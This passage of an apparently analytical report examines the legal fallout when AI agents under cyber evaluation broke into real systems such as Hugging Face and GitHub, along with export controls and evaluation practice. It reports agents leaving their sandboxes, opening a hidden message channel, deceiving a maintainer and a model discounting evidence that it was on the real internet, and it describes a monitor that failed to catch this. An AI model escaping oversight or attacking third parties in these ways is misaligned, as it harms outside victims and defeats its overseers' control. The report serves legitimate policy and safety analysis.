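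Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction, even though the program needed no further direction from him. It held that Morris need only have intended the access, not the damage, which helps prosecutors when an agent causes unplanned damage after a planned break-in. The evaluators' case differs because they wrote instructions to attack a simulation, while Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use.

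*Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) is weaker support. Porsche sent a remote software update to customers' cars, the update caused damage nobody wanted, and a federal court in Georgia found that the owners had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. But Porsche had at least chosen to send something to those cars. The ruling also came early in a civil case, when the judge had to assume that the owners' allegations were true.

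Wilful blindness fits the facts better, at least for OpenAI. Under this doctrine, a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and saw instances of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity brought down the service they were exploiting. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were online again.

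California's complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Missing a sign is careless, but ignoring one is closer to wilful blindness. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message channel or grasp its significance. American courts disagree about whether a prosecutor can combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company. The repairs also count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that is trying not to find out about a hole does not usually patch it. Even a finding of wilful blindness might not be enough for the CFAA's access offences, because it substitutes for knowledge and those offences require intention.

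Anthropic would be harder to charge. It told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. Its prompts carelessly left open where a model could look for the flag, but that is not the same as intending to enter a stranger's database. AISI knew its agents had internet access because it had given it to them. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. But much of what its agents did was on GitHub, where anyone can open an account and propose a change to a public project, so even whether their access was unauthorized is open to dispute.

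The models' beliefs seem to matter less in law than in public discussion. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins largely to its models mistaking real systems for part of the simulation. After further study, it withdrew that explanation as too confident. Mythos 5 in particular had discounted strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and it usually continued when researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that a model's awareness may be relevant to foreseeability and the quality of supervision, but does not by itself determine anyone's legal intent.

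Attacks on real systems are also becoming more foreseeable. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These results may not predict behaviour on real systems, but an evaluator that has read them and runs Mythos 5 with an open connection and no monitoring could hardly call a break-in unexpected.

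Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It specifically covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal or unlawful use. Alston & Bird point out that the order creates no new offence and does not widen the CFAA. The order may make an investigation more likely, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

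### Does British law fit any better?

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) considers how the CMA would apply to the attack. The firm thinks section 1 does not fit, because nobody appears to have intended unauthorized access, and it asks whether Britain needs an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause this kind of harm.

That reading of section 1 seems right. The evaluator intends to access only its own range, so the access it intends is authorized. The break-in elsewhere is unauthorized, but the evaluator neither intends it nor knows about it.

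The answer could change once an evaluator knows that the model is attacking real systems. English courts allow a jury to find intent where a result was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. An evaluator who watched an agent break into strangers' servers, then started the same test again with the same connection open, might well be guilty. No public evidence shows that anyone at the three organisations did this, and AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert.

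Section 3 seems to fit better at first because it covers recklessness and indirect acts. It is also easy to show that the act was unauthorized. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to receiving ordinary emails but not a flood of them sent to disrupt the server. By analogy, a GitHub project that invites proposed changes does not consent to malicious ones.

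But recklessness about permission is not enough, so evaluators who did not know what their agents were doing are again protected. The section would matter most between the moment an operator discovers an attack and the moment it shuts the agent down. If an operator learned that an agent was inside a hospital's network and let it carry on to finish the benchmark, a prosecutor would not need to show that the operator wanted harm. Neither section covers an evaluator that was merely careless beforehand, so the gap that Mishcon de Reya suspects is probably real. AISI's position as a government body raises further questions.

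### What can victims and state governments sue for?

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them. Hugging Face did not announce a lawsuit in response to the attack.

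If a victim did sue, fault would be easiest to prove in a negligence claim, which requires showing a lack of reasonable care but not intent. The evaluators have already supplied much of the evidence. OpenAI says that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that it was not running on these evaluations. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented its incidents. The evaluators could answer that these failings are clear only in hindsight and that they were following common practice, as AISI says of its own settings. Following common practice would protect them only partly, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

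The larger obstacle is that American and English courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and the costs of investigating a break-in and restoring systems may count as such a loss. The victim could try to recover those costs under the CFAA instead, but would have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent.

A claim for breach of contract partly avoids both difficulties. Lowenstein Sandler thinks it may be the most immediate basis for a claim when an agent breaks a platform's rules, and GitHub has confirmed that AISI's agents violated its terms. A contract can exist even if no person clicked "I agree", because most American states have adopted a rule that an electronic agent can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. But a platform's damages would usually be small, and GitHub responded by suspending the account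 and helping clean up. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive has no contract with AISI and would need a different claim, such as misrepresentation.

An outside nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first known suit over the Hugging Face attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access to it. The suit's main aim is to have the court stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST also relies on a California rule, in force since January, that bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI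 Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

This rule removes a defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The group seems aware of this, since Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises its case as a claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and may also object that LASST itself was not hacked.

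State governments moved more slowly. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California issued one in September. California sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation.

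Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to break into anything, which may be why California chose them. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To show a pattern, it says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it describes other intrusions, including one into OpenAI's own critical systems. Some agents reached records with employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out. That objection is partly justified, given what Anthropic and AISI disclosed, although neither has reported anything on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

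As of early December 2026, no criminal charge, settlement or court finding of liability appears to be public. The allegations about what OpenAI knew remain untested.

### Why state AI laws may not have required a report

Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these harms.

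An incident falls into the fourth category only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met, because ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They are most doubtful about the third, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

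They wrote in July, before OpenAI revealed that the agents had a hidden message channel and controlled an internal computing cluster. Those facts strengthen the case for a report, though using a hidden channel does not necessarily mean deceiving the developer. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also think that the attack fell below the state thresholds, and they add that no federal rule requires reports about models in internal use. Even where a state law applies, it requires little more than a summary.

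### What evaluators changed, and what it costs in realism

All three evaluators stopped tests and then tightened the rules for restarting them. Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of internet access in the transcripts. OpenAI paused some training as well, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation, OpenAI now requires monitoring of its reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

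Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the most detailed rules, and asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the only outside connection should be to the model itself. Before starting, the evaluator should confirm that each task has a solution and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access"). A live monitor should end any run that goes outside these limits. AISI is making similar changes, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

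Some of these precautions make a test almost no less realistic. Confirming that a task has a solution, for example, removes one reason for agents to go outside the test environment. In OpenAI's case, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

Cutting off the internet limits a test much more. An agent in a sealed network cannot read a target's website, search for leaked passwords, rent a server or download a tool that the evaluator didn't think to provide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with credentials they had found online. An evaluator can plant similar material inside the sandbox, but the agent can then find only what the evaluator chose to put there.

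Written limits also affect what a test measures. Listing the permitted targets in the prompt gives the model information an attacker would have to find, and a reminder about authorization can change what the model does. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but a criminal would leave the reminders out, so a low score on a carefully worded test might reflect the wording more than the model's ability.

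Live monitoring seems the better option because the agent can work freely until it attempts something prohibited. Stopping it there means the evaluator never learns whether the next step would have succeeded, but that seems acceptable when the step would be a crime against a third party. Monitors can also fail. One that Anthropic designed to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The company's newer live monitors caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

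Anthropic has not ruled out internet access. When a test needs it, the company will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. It has also called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. The Hugging Face attack shows why evaluators are reluctant to give up realism entirely. OpenAI took the attack as evidence that the skills AISI had measured on simulated networks carry over to real systems, and that advanced models can find new ways to break into those systems without seeing the source code.

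## How do export controls limit evaluators' tools, staff and access to models?

The people who run a test have to exchange software, findings and access to models, often across borders. Export controls apply to those exchanges even if the test runs on a sealed network and the evaluator owns every machine in it. An evaluator may need a licence to send an attack tool to a contractor abroad, or to show the tool's source code to a foreign colleague in the same office.

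The published rules are fairly mild for evaluators in countries friendly to the United States. The US government caused more disruption in 2026 with an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use two of the most capable AI models.

### What the Wassenaar controls cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its lists have no legal force until each state writes them into its own rules. In 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers, along with a definition of "intrusion software". To meet it, software must pass two tests:

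- its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections, such as a sandbox that isolates one program from the rest of the machine;
- it takes or alters data on the device, or changes the normal course of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Many exploits and most spyware meet this definition. The controls apply to equipment and software that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and to technical information for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. For example, they cover the system a police force uses to deliver and control the spyware on a dissident's phone, but not the spyware. This spares antivirus companies, which constantly send samples of malicious code across borders, and puts the burden on sellers of complete attack systems.

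The control on technical information caused more trouble. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed rules to carry out the 2013 decision. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports almost 300 comments, many warning that the proposal was too broad, would burden legitimate trade with licences, and could cripple security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product normally explains to that company how an attacker could exploit it. Under the 2013 text, that explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

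The United States went back to the other members instead of amending its proposal, and in December 2017 the members published three changes. They narrowed the wording to tools for "command and control", which fits attack platforms better than the vaguer original. They also excluded products that only provide basic software updates. The most important change for researchers excluded technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

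Both of these exclusions depend on who receives the information. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. A capability evaluation fits neither definition well. If a model under test finds a new flaw in a browser, the evaluator's report to the browser's maker is vulnerability disclosure. But if the evaluator sends the same details to another evaluator to compare how two models attack the browser, the recipient is not responsible for fixing the flaw.

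### The American list and its main exception

The 2021 rule added the American controls to the Export Administration Regulations. Four groups of numbered entries in the Regulations matter to an evaluator.

| Entry | What it covers | What it might mean in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | A purpose-built attack machine |
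| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes | A console for infecting and controlling many machines |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Unpublished notes on getting past a browser's protections |
| 4D001.a and 4E001.a | Software and technology for making the tools in the first two rows | The console's build tools and design documents |

The regulations don't cover anything the evaluator has published. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* add that research may be exempt if the researchers intend to publish the results, and that a university needs no licence to teach penetration testing in a course open to the public. An evaluator can therefore remove its attack software from American export control by posting it where anyone, including criminals, can download it, but may need a licence to send it privately to one trusted laboratory. The British offence of supplying hacking tools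 encourages private sharing instead, because prosecution is less likely when the tools go only to a closed, vetted list of recipients.

For items that remain on the list, an exporter can often use License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), a standing permission to export without an individual licence. Whether it applies depends on the recipient's country and on whether the recipient is a government body. In August 2026, eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's continuously updated but unofficial online text, set roughly the following limits.

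| Recipient | Does ACE apply to attack tools? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest embargoes (groups E:1 and E:2), such as North Korea | No |
| A government body of a country in group D, which includes China and Russia but also Israel and Taiwan | No, apart from narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident-response teams in a few friendly countries |
| A private user in a country in group D:1 or D:5, such as China | Only for subsidiaries of US companies, financial firms, insurers and medical institutions, or for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
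| A private user in most other countries | Yes |
| A government body of a country outside group D, such as the UK | Yes |

"Government" here includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. An American company could therefore send a controlled tool to AISI under ACE, but would need a licence to send it to an equivalent institute in Israel or Taiwan.

Whoever the recipient is, an exporter also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on an information system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. An evaluator who sends a tool for use on a sealed range has no such knowledge. After the incidents of July 2026, someone might argue that an exporter does have reason to know this when the recipient is a laboratory that runs unmonitored agents with open internet access. The argument seems weak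 because the text refers to what "will" happen, not what might, but it would be stronger against an exporter who had read a report of the last escape at that laboratory.

### Foreign staff inside the country

American export law also applies to conversations inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export, known as a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on an ordinary work visa does.

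Deemed export rules do not cover compiled software, the version that a computer runs but people cannot easily read. Letting a foreign employee operate a controlled attack console is therefore not a deemed export, but letting them read its source code is.

ACE removes most of the difficulty. Its restriction on private users in China and similar countries does not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in California can usually work on the source code without a licence. Iranian engineers still need one, as does anyone acting for the government of a group D country. A team that recruits worldwide therefore has to check nationalities before giving people access to a code repository, and sometimes has to keep a colleague out of part of the work.

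### The European and British versions

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, reproduces the Wassenaar entries under the same numbers. Evaluators can generally send listed attack tools from one member state to another without a licence, but need an authorisation to send them outside the Union. A general authorisation, which works somewhat like ACE, may already cover exports to a friendly country. The regulation also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This power is unlikely to affect an evaluator that doesn't sell its software.

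The UK keeps its own list with matching entries and enforces it mainly through the Export Control Order 2008. In both systems, emailing a file abroad is an export, and so is giving someone abroad access to a server from which they can download it. Both exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the US deemed export rule. A laboratory in London can normally show an attack tool's source code to a foreign employee in its own office without an export licence, which a laboratory in San Francisco might need. The London laboratory would still need to consider a licence before the employee took the code to their home country on a laptop.

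### Does a harness, an exploit or a model count?

The negotiators wrote these entries before AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and BIS does not mention AI in its published answers. Whether the entries cover an item depends largely on the phrase "specially designed or modified". In American law, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function, but a release clause can exempt software developed for general purposes.

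The harness is the easiest of the three to classify. It is the program that connects a model to its tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A plain harness with a command line and a browser is probably not controlled, because programmers use the same software for everyday work and any attack is in the commands the model writes. That changes as the evaluator adds attack functions. A harness that packages exploits, delivers them to targets, hides them from antivirus software and lets the model control captured machines from a console does much the same job as a commercial penetration-testing platform, and BIS confirms that some of those platforms are on the list.

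Only some of the attack stages carry this risk. The controls don't cover port scanners, which an agent would use for target research, or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. BIS also excludes penetration-testing tools that have no design features for avoiding detection, but this exclusion may be narrower than it sounds, since software can also meet the definition by defeating protections. In general, an evaluator is most likely to need a lawyer when it builds tools for avoiding detection and for remote command.

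Attack platforms commonly encrypt the traffic between the console and the captured machines. As long as the encryption works, an older entry for encryption software, 5D002, takes precedence over the cyber entries. The tool is still controlled, but a different exception applies, with its own conditions. If the evaluator separately shares the parts of the source code unrelated to encryption, the cyber entries can apply again.

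BIS does not treat an exploit as a controlled cybersecurity item, even if it is unpublished, and would not ask a company to reveal an undisclosed flaw to get a licence. Its reasoning does not depend on who wrote the exploit, so one written by a model should get the same treatment. The main exception is offensive exploits for military use, which may fall under the separate, stricter rules for arms exports.

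A transcript of a long test may be more sensitive than the exploit the model produced, because it can show how the model mapped a browser's protections, which approaches failed and why the last one worked. If that information amounts to technology for developing intrusion software, it falls under 4E001.c, even though the finished exploit does not. Evaluators often exchange transcripts because a score alone does not show how the model earned it. They can reduce the risk of breaching export controls by removing the technical details, but then the recipient is less likely to spot a scoring mistake.

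The model itself is the hardest case to classify. A literal reading of 4D004 might cover a model that writes a working exploit, because the model has generated intrusion software. But developers train general models for many kinds of work, and the abilities that help a model write exploits also help it repair programs. It is difficult to call those abilities peculiarly responsible for generating intrusion software.

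The words "or modified" are less clear. A company that trains a model further on thousands of exploits has arguably modified it for a listed purpose. A helpful-only model seems less likely to count, because its developer has stopped it refusing requests of every kind, not just those about hacking. A version with looser limits for security professionals falls between the two. If BIS concluded that such models are on the list, companies would need to check whether ACE covers the export before giving a copy to a foreign evaluator. Most evaluators never receive a copy, though. They send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers, and it is doubtful that this counts as an export.

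### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

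An official gave the reasons in Axios' *Scoop*: another company said it had found a way around the safeguards on Mythos, and Anthropic did not hold back the models when the administration asked it to. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

The two sides disagreed about what the other company had shown. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a bypass of Fable's safeguards serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic described a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The dispute was in effect over how to interpret a capability test, and the government settled it for the time being by restricting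 the model.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, even though the letter did not require it to cut off Americans.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had barred every foreigner from an entire product.

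Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide ban. It is hard to see how a power limited to military-intelligence users in a few countries extends to a hospital in Canada or a university in Norway.

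The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the partners were American organisations. Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, the model with the wider audience. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The episode had lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Such volatility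 could make it hard for a foreign laboratory to plan a three-month test.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

For years, BIS held that using software remotely over the internet is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. It took this position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown points out were still on the agency's website when the letter went out. BIS's answers on the cyber entries follow the same logic, so a penetration tester who runs attack software on a server in the United States against a client abroad has not exported the software.

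To defend the letter, Commerce would have to explain what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a prompt. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers: the model's weights, its outputs, or any access to the running model.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Export law fits weights best, because sending a copy abroad is plainly a transfer. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these include some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

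A model's outputs reach the user. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and an explanation of how to build an attack platform might qualify. This argument seems more promising for Commerce, but it would support controlling particular answers, not every answer to every foreigner. It would also be hard to apply when a model gives a customer a finished exploit, because BIS says finished exploits are not controlled cybersecurity items.

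The broadest reading of export controls, which treats access to a model as a release of it, is a considerable stretch according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. Someone who chats with Fable learns nothing about its weights or design.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing inside it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct something like the source code from compiled software, yet the rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good answer under the existing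 text but less persuasive as policy, because distilling a model at scale may well be easier than reconstructing a large program by hand.

The essay also suggests that Fable might be exempt because Anthropic had already made it widely available, as with published software. This argument looks weaker, because if using a model does not release it, letting the public use it does not publish it either. Anthropic's lawyers could make both arguments in the alternative, though a judge would probably notice the tension between them.

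In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to its controls. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Even if it did, Commerce would have to show that a model is an item subject to export control before it could restrict access to it.

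Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington to have the letter struck down. It argued, among other things, that the government lacked statutory authority and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a different statute protects from some trade restrictions. The controls ended a week later, which probably removed the main reason for the case. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a public ruling on the letter, so the government can still cite it as a precedent.

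### Which foreign evaluators lost access?

The letter's terms covered every foreign contractor and university, as well as AISI, which is part of a foreign government. It is not publicly known whether AISI lost access between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic announced that it had disabled the models for everyone, which suggests that AISI did lose access, but the company might have treated a government tester differently from a customer, or AISI might not have been testing those models at the time.

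After the order, it was hard to predict who would have access even to an older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given it to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept their access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the programme but then learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep using the preview. ENISA is the clearest known example of a foreign public body that missed out, though it lost promised access rather than a test in progress.

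AISI had Mythos 5 by late July, when it ran the tests that iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes. Under a letter like the one of 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give AISI the model.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI, although comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports later that month that AISI would not receive new models from either company. The June controls had already ended, so they cannot have required either decision. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were aligning themselves with their government, but Anthropic gave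 no public explanation.

Foreign evaluators have still been able to test some new models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 the same month, and AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But their access depends on the developer's goodwill, and the US government has now shown that it is willing to block that access at very short notice, whatever the developer wants.

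### The November rule

The next formal rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerned chips, not models. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round limits on advanced chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

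Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than an outside team needs for most hacking tests. The rule would mainly affect evaluators that have a Chinese parent company and rent computing on an industrial scale.

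The method is more interesting for other evaluators. BIS avoided the weakest part of the June letter by attaching the licence to the sale and transfer of the chips, physical goods it clearly controls, rather than declaring every remote session an export.

The same rule formally removed entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of certain advanced models. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not repeal it for another 18 months. No entry on the American list now refers specifically to model weights. BIS can still send another letter, and Mayer Brown suggests that it could also publish a temporary entry for models above stated technical limits, which would at least tell developers in advance what the government is worried about.

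### Four parties share one test

In a hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco wants to test an unreleased model on a new range. A private company in Tel Aviv builds the range, and a government institute in London will repeat the test independently. One of the developer's engineers in California is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The developer's lawyers are treating the harness as 4D004 software because it includes an unencrypted console for delivering malicious code and controlling captured machines.

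| What the developer shares | With whom | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | The range builder | No, under ACE, unless the builder is acting for the Israeli government |
| The harness | The London institute | No, under ACE, because the UK is outside group D |
| The harness's source code | The engineer | No, under ACE, unless the engineer is acting for the Chinese government |
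| An exploit the model wrote | Any of them | Probably not, unless it falls under the arms rules |
| A report with scores and a general account of the attack | Any of them | No |
| Full transcripts with unpublished methods for defeating protections | Any of them | Possibly controlled, but ACE covers it on the same conditions as the harness |
| Remote use of the model | Any of them | Not on BIS's older view; yes under a letter like that of 12 June |
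| A copy of the model's weights | The London institute | Probably not, since no entry for weights remains, unless BIS sends a letter |

The condition about the Israeli government is a real risk because companies that build ranges often have military customers. If the builder plans to reuse the harness in a project for the defence ministry, the developer should apply for a licence first. It is simpler to keep the harness in California and run it against the range over the internet, which BIS does not regard as an export. BIS is similarly lenient about exploits that end up on a computer abroad. But if the agent installs the whole console on a machine in Tel Aviv, the developer may have exported the console.

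The London institute has to follow both British and American export rules. If it improves the harness and sends it to Tel Aviv, that is an export from the UK and also a re-export under American law, which still applies to American software after it leaves the country. ACE covers re-exports on the same terms, but it doesn't affect British law, so the institute must separately check whether a British general licence applies. It must make the same check before sending the improved version back to San Francisco.

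The June letter was much more disruptive for the engineer than the ordinary rules. Under ACE, she can read the source code of the attack console. If the test had involved Mythos 5, then from 12 June she, the range builder and the institute could not have sent the model a prompt without a licence. After 26 June she could have returned to work on it, but the other two would have remained shut out unless the government had named them as trusted partners. A developer that wanted to keep at least its American testers working through another such letter would need to know the nationality of everyone with a login, including its contractors' staff, before the letter arrived.

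## Which stages of an attack go unmeasured, and is the law the reason?

Evaluators know most about how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and least about the parts of an attack that involve strangers, such as hijacking someone's computer to launch the attack, deceiving a software maintainer, or hiding from a security team that doesn't know a test is under way. Anti-hacking law forbids some of these tests, but evaluators have also neglected skills they could lawfully test on their own machines.

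### Where the tests cluster

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, sorted existing benchmarks by the seven steps of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. They found several on building exploits, but called coverage "very limited" for delivering an attack, installing it and commanding it remotely. Most reconnaissance tests were written. Ten months later, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, reviewed 11 widely used benchmarks and still found none that covered remote command.

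Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to cover the whole attack chain. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked seven common types of attack, and looked for the steps that took human attackers the most effort. They then chose 50 unpublished challenges that test those steps. Their list of covered techniques has eight entries for exploitation, five for reconnaissance, three for installation and four for each of the other stages.

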